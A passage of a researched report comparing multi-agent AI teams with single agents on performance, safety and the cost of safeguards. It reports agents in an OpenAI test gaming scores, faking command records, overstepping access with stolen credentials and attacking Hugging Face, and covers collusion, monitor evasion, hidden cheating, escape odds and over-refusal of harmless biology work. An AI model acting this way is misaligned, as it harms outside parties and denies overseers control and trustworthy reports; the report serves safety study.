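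All these models are well behind GPT-6 Astra. Better models will exceed any fixed threshold on more tasks, which favours single agents on those tasks. But single agents mostly fail at the tasks that still separate AI from AGI, so a threshold of 45% wouldn't rule out teams where they matter most. The experiment does rule out the view that more agents are generally better.

The comparison also may not have been fair. The researchers write that they gave every arrangement the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. (A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a short word.) But the teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, and centralised teams succeeded about as often as a single agent with less than a third as many successes per token. The teams therefore probably used more computation. If so, their losses are stronger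 evidence against using teams, and their gain on financial analysis is less impressive.

### What error amplification means

The researchers also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, taken from the logs, of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. They are not ratios of failure rates, because on the four original benchmarks a single agent failed 53% of the tasks, independent teams 63% and centralised teams 54%. In the regression, error amplification had no clear effect on performance once the other measures were included.

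Agents in an independent team don't read each other's work, so a mistake goes straight into the answer. In a centralised team, an orchestrator can catch it. Centralised teams lost track of relevant facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. But more communication also led to new mistakes. In hybrid teams, agents misread messages or got in one another's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. These errors were unintentional, and an orchestrator that catches them might still miss an agent that misbehaves on purpose.

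### Teamwork or extra computation

Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls, while a single agent that answers once makes one. If the team does better, either the discussion or the extra calls may be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tries to separate the two in *PACE* by also giving the single model several attempts and taking its most common answer.

The clearest case in *PACE* uses results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents who debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the same five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the group would have been more accurate if it had voted without debating.

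A simple model in *PACE* explains how talking can hurt. In each round, let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent changes to the right answer, and $b$ the chance that a right agent changes to a wrong one. Discussion raises the agents' average accuracy only while that accuracy is below

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 30% and $b$ is 10%, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 67% accuracy improve to about 70% after a round, while agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. This limit resembles the threshold in the Google study. It arises because a group that is mostly right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The model treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but the limit would rise if better agents were also better at recognising a good argument.

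Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies in this way. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 showed no gain once the single model could take several samples. Eight studies compared teams with repeated samples or with a single agent on a similar budget, and in all eight the teams did worse on average. Most of the evidence concerns questions with short answers, where a vote is easy. A majority vote can't choose among five different computer programs, so for that kind of work an agent has to read the attempts and choose one.

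Reading also uses many tokens. If prompts and answers are equally long, five agents that read one another's answers once use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, and ten agents use as many as 65.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. On tasks that required several linked inferences, a single agent matched or beat the teams across several families of models. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that when one agent summarises material for another, the summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

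The theorem is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader that uses all the information it is given. Real models overlook things in long documents, and a good summary can help them. The theorem also assumes that the single agent can see all the evidence. When the evidence is divided among several agents, together they can work out something that none of them could alone. For example, if three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, they need all three digits to tell whether the total is odd, because any two give no information about the answer.

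Agents that can talk to each other may still fail to pool what they know. In an experiment in *PACE*, agents built on an open-weight model each received part of the evidence for a four-way choice and then debated. They did worse than random guessing, and worse than agents who received messages with irrelevant content. This is weak evidence because the experiment tested only one model on one kind of puzzle.

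### Long tasks in small pieces

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps and giving each to a fresh call of the model. No single agent comes close to this result. The paper also cites a proof that the advantage of teams over single agents can grow without limit as tasks get longer.

Dividing a task into small steps helps because several agents can vote on each step. A single agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and practically no chance of completing a million. If five such agents vote on every step and their errors are independent, a step goes wrong only when at least three of them err together, which happens about once in 100 million steps. They then have a 99% chance of completing a million steps.

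This calculation depends almost entirely on the agents making errors independently. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* includes a model in which agents share some fraction of their failures, and no number of votes can remove a shared failure. If a tenth of the errors in the example were common to all five agents, as could easily happen with copies of one model, one step in 10,000 would still go wrong, and the million-step task would again be almost certain to fail. The method also requires somebody to know the steps beforehand, which is possible for many puzzles and procedures but much less often for research into new kinds of AI.

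The same model helps reconcile the results for and against teams. In it, each step's chance of failure depends on how much text the agent has to attend to and how much thinking it can do. The risk rises for a single agent as its context fills up, and for a team at each handover. A single agent therefore does better on short problems with tightly linked steps. A team does better on very long problems if each step needs only a little information from the one before.

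### Why teams break down

Some of the losses come from poor design, which developers can improve. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and failure to check the result. The NeurIPS version of the paper expands the collection to more than 1,600 logs. The logs cover GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models that are now old, so the mix of failures has probably changed.

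Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Giving the agents clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and organising their work differently raised it by 15.6. So better design can help, but even with these easy repairs the system still failed most of its tasks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasts in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another forecast, a chain of agents passed along evidence without checking whether it had any substance, and the system produced a confident probability. Each agent could reasonably have relied on an earlier one to check the evidence, as people in large organisations often do.

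Catalogues of failures can't show how much harm each kind of failure does. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which presents a newer catalogue, looks only at discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore one another just as often in discussions that end well, then that habit isn't what causes the wrong answers. The paper's categories are meant to help developers spot a failing discussion early, which would be useful even if the causes remain unclear.

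These failures count against Kaplan's hope that connecting existing models will be quick. The designers got the roles, handovers and checks wrong even though the teams had only a few agents and narrow tasks.

### Teams that include people

Kaplan and Rosenberg both want people to be part of the network. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with an AI system. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combining them worked less well for making decisions than for creating something.

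Most of the AI in those experiments was far weaker than today's, and a typical team was one person with one program, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The reason for the losses may still apply, which is that a person working with a stronger AI has to know when to overrule it, and someone who could reliably tell would already be nearly as good as the AI. As AI improves, people will more often be the weaker partner.

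In a later, more encouraging field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But the experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything to the AI. Kaplan needs that comparison to show that people would make his network more capable.

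A designer may have good reason to keep people in a network for safety even if they lower its performance. Doing so gives up some capability for safety, which is the tradeoff that collective methods are supposed to avoid.

### More per token or more per day

Nearly all these comparisons measure how much a system achieves with a given amount of computation. Development speed depends on how much a system achieves by a given date. A team can achieve more than a single agent by that date even if it achieves less with the same amount of computation.

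Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, sends out several subagents to work at the same time, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the list and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

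The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of searching the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that teams work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't measure what teamwork adds when the team and the single agent use the same number of tokens. It also comes from an unpublished test of the company's own product. Anthropic found most programming a poor fit for teams at the time because it has fewer parts that can run in parallel. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did, which favours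 training better single models.

Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Some of that saving came from letting each agent use several tools at once, which a single agent could also do.

If a task takes a single agent ten hours, then on the most favourable of these figures a team does it in one hour with 3.75 times as many tokens. The team therefore uses 37.5 times as much computing power while it runs, so chips that could run 75 single agents can run only two teams. In ten hours the single agents finish 75 tasks and the teams finish 20, but the teams deliver their first results after one hour instead of ten.

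Teams are therefore a good choice when everything else is waiting for one result, and a poor choice when there is a long queue of separate tasks and too few chips. AI companies face both situations. Even where a team is the right choice, the part of the work that has to happen in order limits what it can save. If a share $s$ must happen in order and $n$ agents divide the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

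$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

When a fifth of the work is sequential, ten agents finish about 3.6 times as fast as one, and a million agents finish at most five times as fast. In AI development, the sequential part includes training runs that last weeks or months, and experiments that nobody can plan until earlier ones finish. Kaplan's network might save time by avoiding some of those training runs, but adding more agents would not shorten the rest.

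## Evidence on whether groups of agents are safer than single agents

A developer might still choose a team that is no faster than a single agent if the team is safer. The evidence on safety is newer and more limited than the evidence on performance. It consists mostly of arguments, an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, and an accident at OpenAI involving more than a thousand agents.

### Reasons to expect a group to be safer

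There are four arguments that groups of agents are safer than single agents. Agents have to send messages to work together, and people can read those messages, which is the basis of Kaplan's proposed audits. Agents can check one another's work. Each agent can have a limited role, with access only to the tools and data it needs, as Drexler proposed. And if no agent controls the whole system, one bad agent can do only limited damage.

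*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers would regulate visible interactions between agents, whereas the developers of a single AGI have to align a hidden thought process. The overseers could assign responsibilities, slow down exchanges that look dangerous and cut off an agent that misbehaves.

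Several checks can also be much stronger than one, but only if they don't tend to fail in the same cases. The same condition applies to agents that vote on each step of a long task. Tomašev and colleagues include it in their own argument for layered defences, and a network of copies of one model may not meet it.

### Reasons for doubt

In 2025, Hammond and more than forty co-authors published a report on the risks of multi-agent systems. According to Ruan's summary in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), they distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. In conflict, the agents' goals clash. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. The report also lists seven factors that make failures more likely, including selection pressure and emergent agency, where a group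 comes to pursue goals that none of its members has.

Collusion is the most direct threat to mutual checking, and agents can collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by monitoring the market. Because the algorithms sent no messages, an auditor who checked only for messages would not have detected the collusion.

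Mistakes can also spread when agents rely on one another's work, as they did in some of the teams that Google tested. When harm results from many small contributions, it may be unclear which agent or owner is responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands." They also worry that when agents in the network compete, customers may prefer careless ones, because rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive.

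People may not be able to keep up with the volume of exchanges between agents. Anthropic warns in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, while exchanges between agents could come to outnumber those involving people.

Tests of single agents can miss all of this. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of seeing no escapes. A developer who runs 1,200 agents in isolation should expect one or two. If the 1,200 agents can communicate and they copy any success, there is a 70% chance that all of them escape, even though each agent's own chance of finding a way out is still one in 1,000.

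### AGI that nobody notices

Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, a different specialist agent handles each step of producing a financial report. This is the kind of work on which Google's teams gained most. A network with enough specialists in enough fields could do nearly all the work that people do.

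They expect costs to push the economy in this direction. Most tasks don't justify the price of the most powerful model, so businesses will use cheaper specialised agents, and standard protocols will let agents from different companies find and use one another. The network could gain abilities gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced an orchestrator that divided up tasks better. People might also do narrow jobs that the agents assign to them.

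A company that trains a single powerful model can test it before release. A patchwork AGI might have no release date, and each company would see only its own agent, which would be well short of AGI. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the network for signs of general ability. One sign is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone. Another is that agents form stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which they call "intelligence cores". Detecting either sign would require a view of the whole network, which nobody has today.

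They propose four layers of safeguards:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Build limits into the rules by which agents trade and communicate | Controlled access to the outside world, automatic halts, identities tied to a legal owner |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Resistance to malicious prompts, a reliable way to stop each agent |
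| Monitoring and oversight | Detect dangerous group behaviour and respond to it | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, searches for intelligence cores |
| Regulatory mechanisms | Provide outside authority and hold owners to account | Liability for collective harm, insurance, international standards |

Under the first layer, for example, an agent might have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. A sudden jump in transactions could trigger a halt. The system would also have to track every task that agents delegate, because an agent might have handed work to others before it was stopped.

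This design is only a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a basic difficulty with it. The network is valuable only if it can affect the real world, but every connection to the world is a possible route for harm. They propose having people approve consequential actions, but expect that a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

Tomašev and colleagues agree with Kaplan about how AGI may arise, but they treat it as a safety problem. They worry most about a network that becomes an AGI without anyone intending it, because developers who build one deliberately can include safeguards from the start. This distinction favours Kaplan, who plans to build one deliberately. But Tomašev and colleagues attribute the safety to the safeguards, and they doubt that any single measure would be enough.

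### The same models alone and in organisations

Developers train individual models to follow ethical rules. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of such models behave as ethically as single models. They used 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy of AI agents that proposed solutions to business problems and a team of agents that built software. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, calls such teams AI organisations.

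The organisations achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but followed the rules of behaviour less well. Shen and colleagues checked whether refusals or biased scoring could explain this gap. A single agent that refuses a dubious task scores well on ethics and badly on effectiveness, but the gap persisted when they left refusals out. It also appeared in a set of answers that people rated without knowing which system had produced them.

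Shen and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. Agents that worked on a small part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. As an example of the first cause, suppose a company wants more income from subscriptions. One agent sets the prices, and another, assigned to reduce cancellations, designs a page on which the cancel button is hard to find. A single agent with the whole job might ask whether the plan is fair to customers, but no agent on the team is responsible for asking that.

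These causes weaken two of the four reasons for expecting groups to be safer. A limited role restricts what an agent can do, but it may also restrict what the agent considers. Agents that can check one another don't necessarily do so. Kaplan could reply that a better organisation would repeat the rules to every agent and let one of them reject the result. That might well help, but the safety would then come from the design rather than the number of agents.

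These teams performed better than single agents but were less safe. The experiment is limited as evidence about AGI because it concerns ethical lapses in ordinary business tasks, which are far from an attempt to escape human control. Unscrupulous plans may also work better in business, in which case a single agent that pursued the same goals equally effectively might behave just as badly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

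In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to parts of its production systems. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents they identified ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

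Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so much of their later work, including the attack, was an effort to learn how to fool it. This belief was apparently false, and sharing information did not stop the group from acting on it. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

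The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one that refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Mutual checking requires at least one of these, because an agent that refuses privately leaves the others free to continue.

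The group did develop rules. Agents appointed owners for shared work and could order a hold or a veto. By 13 July some were signing messages cryptographically so that others could not impersonate them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend similar measures as safeguards, but here the measures mainly helped the agents coordinate their cheating. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. Another, which had obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that the board had not prohibited their use and treated this as a substitute for the owner's permission to see what they opened.

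Checking did work in at least one case. An agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, worried that this would be a form of manipulation, and asked the board for consent or a veto. METR reports that the agents dropped the idea because of ethical concerns.

It is harder to say whether the group behaved worse than its members would have alone, because there was no control group, but OpenAI's report allows a rough comparison. On 8 May, during training, a single agent with an impossible task tried to get around the limits on its internet access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly with information from an earlier message board. So the bad behaviour began with individual agents, and communication made it more effective. The July attack spread in a similar way, with participation among agents on the board rising quickly from about 20% to more than 90% once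 one agent had shown that a first step worked.

METR thinks the group did things that even long-running single agents probably could not have done, partly because some agents gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination had helped and how much had distracted the agents.

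OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own communication channels, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Training agents to be good teammates may therefore also make them more willing to cooperate when they shouldn't, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to build AGI from teams.

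OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. In its later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. These are the company's own figures, but they are a good reason not to assume that agents in ordinary products would behave like the ones in the test.

### What the record of messages was good for

Kaplan wants to make a network safe by auditing what its agents say to one another. OpenAI's agents left an enormous record of such messages, which was very useful to investigators afterwards. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and within days had reconstructed which agents made each discovery, which gave orders and how the attack spread. They could attribute nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents whose transcripts they had.

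The investigators could not learn why agents joined the attack from the messages alone. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context, although other agents often understood them at once, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. The investigators therefore relied on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. An auditor who saw only the exchanges between agents, as Kaplan proposes, would have missed much of what these transcripts showed.

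The investigators also could not fully trust the record. Some agents had communicated outside it, though probably not much. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at deceiving the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

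There was also far too much for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found the analysis agents unreliable and inclined to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and an analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed because the board had approved it. METR found no specific sign of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. AI auditors in Kaplan's network might also share the faults of the agents they audit.

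The record did not prevent the attack, although people at OpenAI had seen parts of it in time:

- In late May, a team observed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an improvised board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
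- On 8 July, agents set up new boards, and the main attack followed from 11 to 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with the attack. Hugging Face had already shut them out and announced the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that the significance of the communication was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also claims that its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI designed this monitoring knowing what it should have caught. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert did not.

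OpenAI also set limits on METR's account. The investigation did not cover the activity in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR reports that the unexplained removals did not matter to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions.

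This network didn't follow Kaplan's or Goertzel's design. It had no agreed rules for protecting outsiders and no human participants who could vote, and the agents were not supposed to be in contact. The incident therefore can't show that a carefully designed network would fail, but it does show that agents may create channels their designers didn't plan, and that a detailed record protects people only if someone understands it and acts in time.

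Central control was useful once OpenAI understood what was happening. On 20 July it stopped the tests and disabled the 311 repositories that agents had used for their messages. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and wider pauses followed. It could act quickly because it ran the models and owned or rented the computers. In a network with no central owner, like Goertzel's, somebody would first have had to persuade computer owners around the world to switch off their machines.

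## Experiments on what safety measures cost in capability

The race models are based on the assumption that safety slows developers down, but Kaplan denies that it has to. Researchers can measure part of safety's effect by testing the same model with and without a safety measure. In the experiments so far, the effect ranges from a loss of half the model's accuracy to a gain in capability, and depends heavily on how developers carry out the measure.

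### How to measure an alignment tax

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training, defines the tax as a fall in test scores. Let $\theta_0$ be a model before safety training, $\theta$ the same model afterwards, and $J$ its score on tests of reasoning. The tax is

$$\max\{0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\}.$$

If the score falls from 63% to 56%, the tax is 7 points. Without the max, the tax is negative when safety training raises the score.

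Test scores don't show whether a safety measure uses more computing power or makes the model refuse harmless requests. A filter that reads every answer, for example, doesn't change the model's abilities, but it uses extra computing power on each answer and blocks some acceptable ones. These drawbacks also mean little unless we know how much safety the measure adds, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless.

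*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the tax, which indicated that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions also reported some loss of performance after training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later study found that this training reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models worked best of the remedies the study tried, but a slight loss remained.

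### Safety training for reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the tax in reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They took an open model of 32 billion parameters that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable refusals. In one version, SafeChain, a long chain of reasoning came before each answer. In the other, DirectRefusal, the reasoning was short and always the same. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

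| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason made it much more likely to help with harmful requests. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than before it was trained to reason. Every example in the dataset had the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to reason less on every task. If so, much of the loss in accuracy came from the crude dataset.

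SafeChain's 7-point loss is more informative, though one of the three tests has only 30 problems, so the model's fall there from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. Its scores also fell on the two larger tests. These results contradict an earlier paper by SafeChain's developers, which reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models make this less certain. SafeChain training lowered one model's score on a science test by only 1 point and reduced its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since that model got worse on both measures, its training was well below the safety-speed frontier, and somebody could presumably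 do better.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the first of these models lost little because a related model had written the SafeChain data, so the training text resembled its own writing. Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. Some methods build safety examples from a reasoning model's own output, and another freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check.

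The same training can also reduce one model's capability much more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied one alignment method to two small models. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1's score fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both became more truthful, by 7 and 5 points respectively. A model of the AI race therefore can't use a single figure for how much capability a method takes away.

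*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to Kaplan's view that safety is easier to build in at the start. It added synthetic alignment data to the text a model first learns from, which improved alignment and appeared to affect general capability only marginally. But the method worked alongside later safety training, so the result doesn't show that developers could skip that stage. The paper also studies training a single model, which is the approach Kaplan wants to replace.

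### The running cost of safety classifiers

Developers can block dangerous exchanges without changing the model itself by adding a separate program, called a classifier, to screen them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system at Anthropic. The model alone refused 14% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden information about chemical weapons, while the system with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

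A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a version that was more robust and used far less compute. Its first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more compute.

An intermediate version of the system shows why checking in stages saves so much. Its first classifier cost about a third as much to run as its second, and about 10% of exchanges went on to the second. The total cost was therefore

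$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43$$

of what the second classifier would have cost if it had read everything. With the probe as well, the final system cost 40 times less than the single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues had started with. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1%. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, where the first version had added about 3,800 refusals.

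*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that the 1% figure comes from Claude Opus 4.0 and the 0.05% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the improvement is too large for the difference in models to matter much. In one year, Anthropic made a safety measure stronger while reducing its overhead and its nuisance to users, and so shifted the frontier. A race model that used the 2025 overhead would have been badly out of date by 2026.

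An average over all users can hide a large loss of capability for a few of them. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless ones, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't measure how much capability a safeguard removes, but it suggests that a safeguard most people never notice could block a good deal of a biologist's work, and that much of this loss is avoidable.

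Monitoring agents for misbehaviour may take more compute than filtering answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company now monitors all of the model's tool use for outside customers, at "significant compute cost", but doesn't give a figure.

### Safety measures that improve performance

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported that process supervision, a safety measure, had a "negative alignment tax" because it also improved results in mathematics. Developers usually train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. Under process supervision, they reward each correct step instead. This teaches the model to reason in ways people have approved, and makes it less likely to reach a right answer by a method nobody would want.

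Developers have a selfish reason to adopt a safety measure with a negative tax, even if no law or treaty requires it. The most important example is written reasoning, which Shah and colleagues say helps both performance and oversight.

This argument has limits. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that nobody knew whether its result would hold outside mathematics, where it is often harder to tell whether a step is correct. Developers also tend to adopt profitable measures without being asked, so the measures people still argue about will mostly be ones with drawbacks. A measure that makes models more capable may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

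### Keeping written reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. The opportunity exists because a model has to write down its steps to solve hard enough tasks, but nothing guarantees that those steps will stay readable or complete.

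*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of a model's reasoning: legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Another AI model can score both with little compute. The paper warns that good scores don't show how the reasoning would look if a model were trying to evade its monitors.

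Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used these measures to study what readability costs. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, so they trained an open OpenAI model to reason more briefly. Its readability on a set of science questions, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then retrained it with a reward for reasoning that makes the answer predictable. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each with its own answer $o_i$. The reward is

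$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer and $|o_i|$ is the answer's length. The reward is high if an answer is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the others. Vague reasoning that could lead anywhere earns almost nothing. A penalty for changing which answers follow from a given chain of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

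On the science questions, retraining recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. Undoing a fifth of the shortening would have given up the same share of the saving, but might have recovered only about a fifth of the readability. On competition mathematics, retraining recovered only 24% of the readability and gave up 27% of the saving, which is no better than undoing part of the shortening. Accuracy held steady or improved on the two other tests that Anwar and colleagues report. The drawback of retraining in this experiment was therefore mainly longer reasoning, and how much longer depended on the task.

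Anwar and colleagues also retrained a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Before retraining, the model cheated 86% of the time and solved 11% of tasks honestly, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1% of the cheating. Afterwards, it cheated 27% of the time and solved 49% of tasks honestly, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating. Retraining made this model both safer and much more capable, but a developer with a healthy model has less to gain, because the researchers deliberately started with a damaged one.

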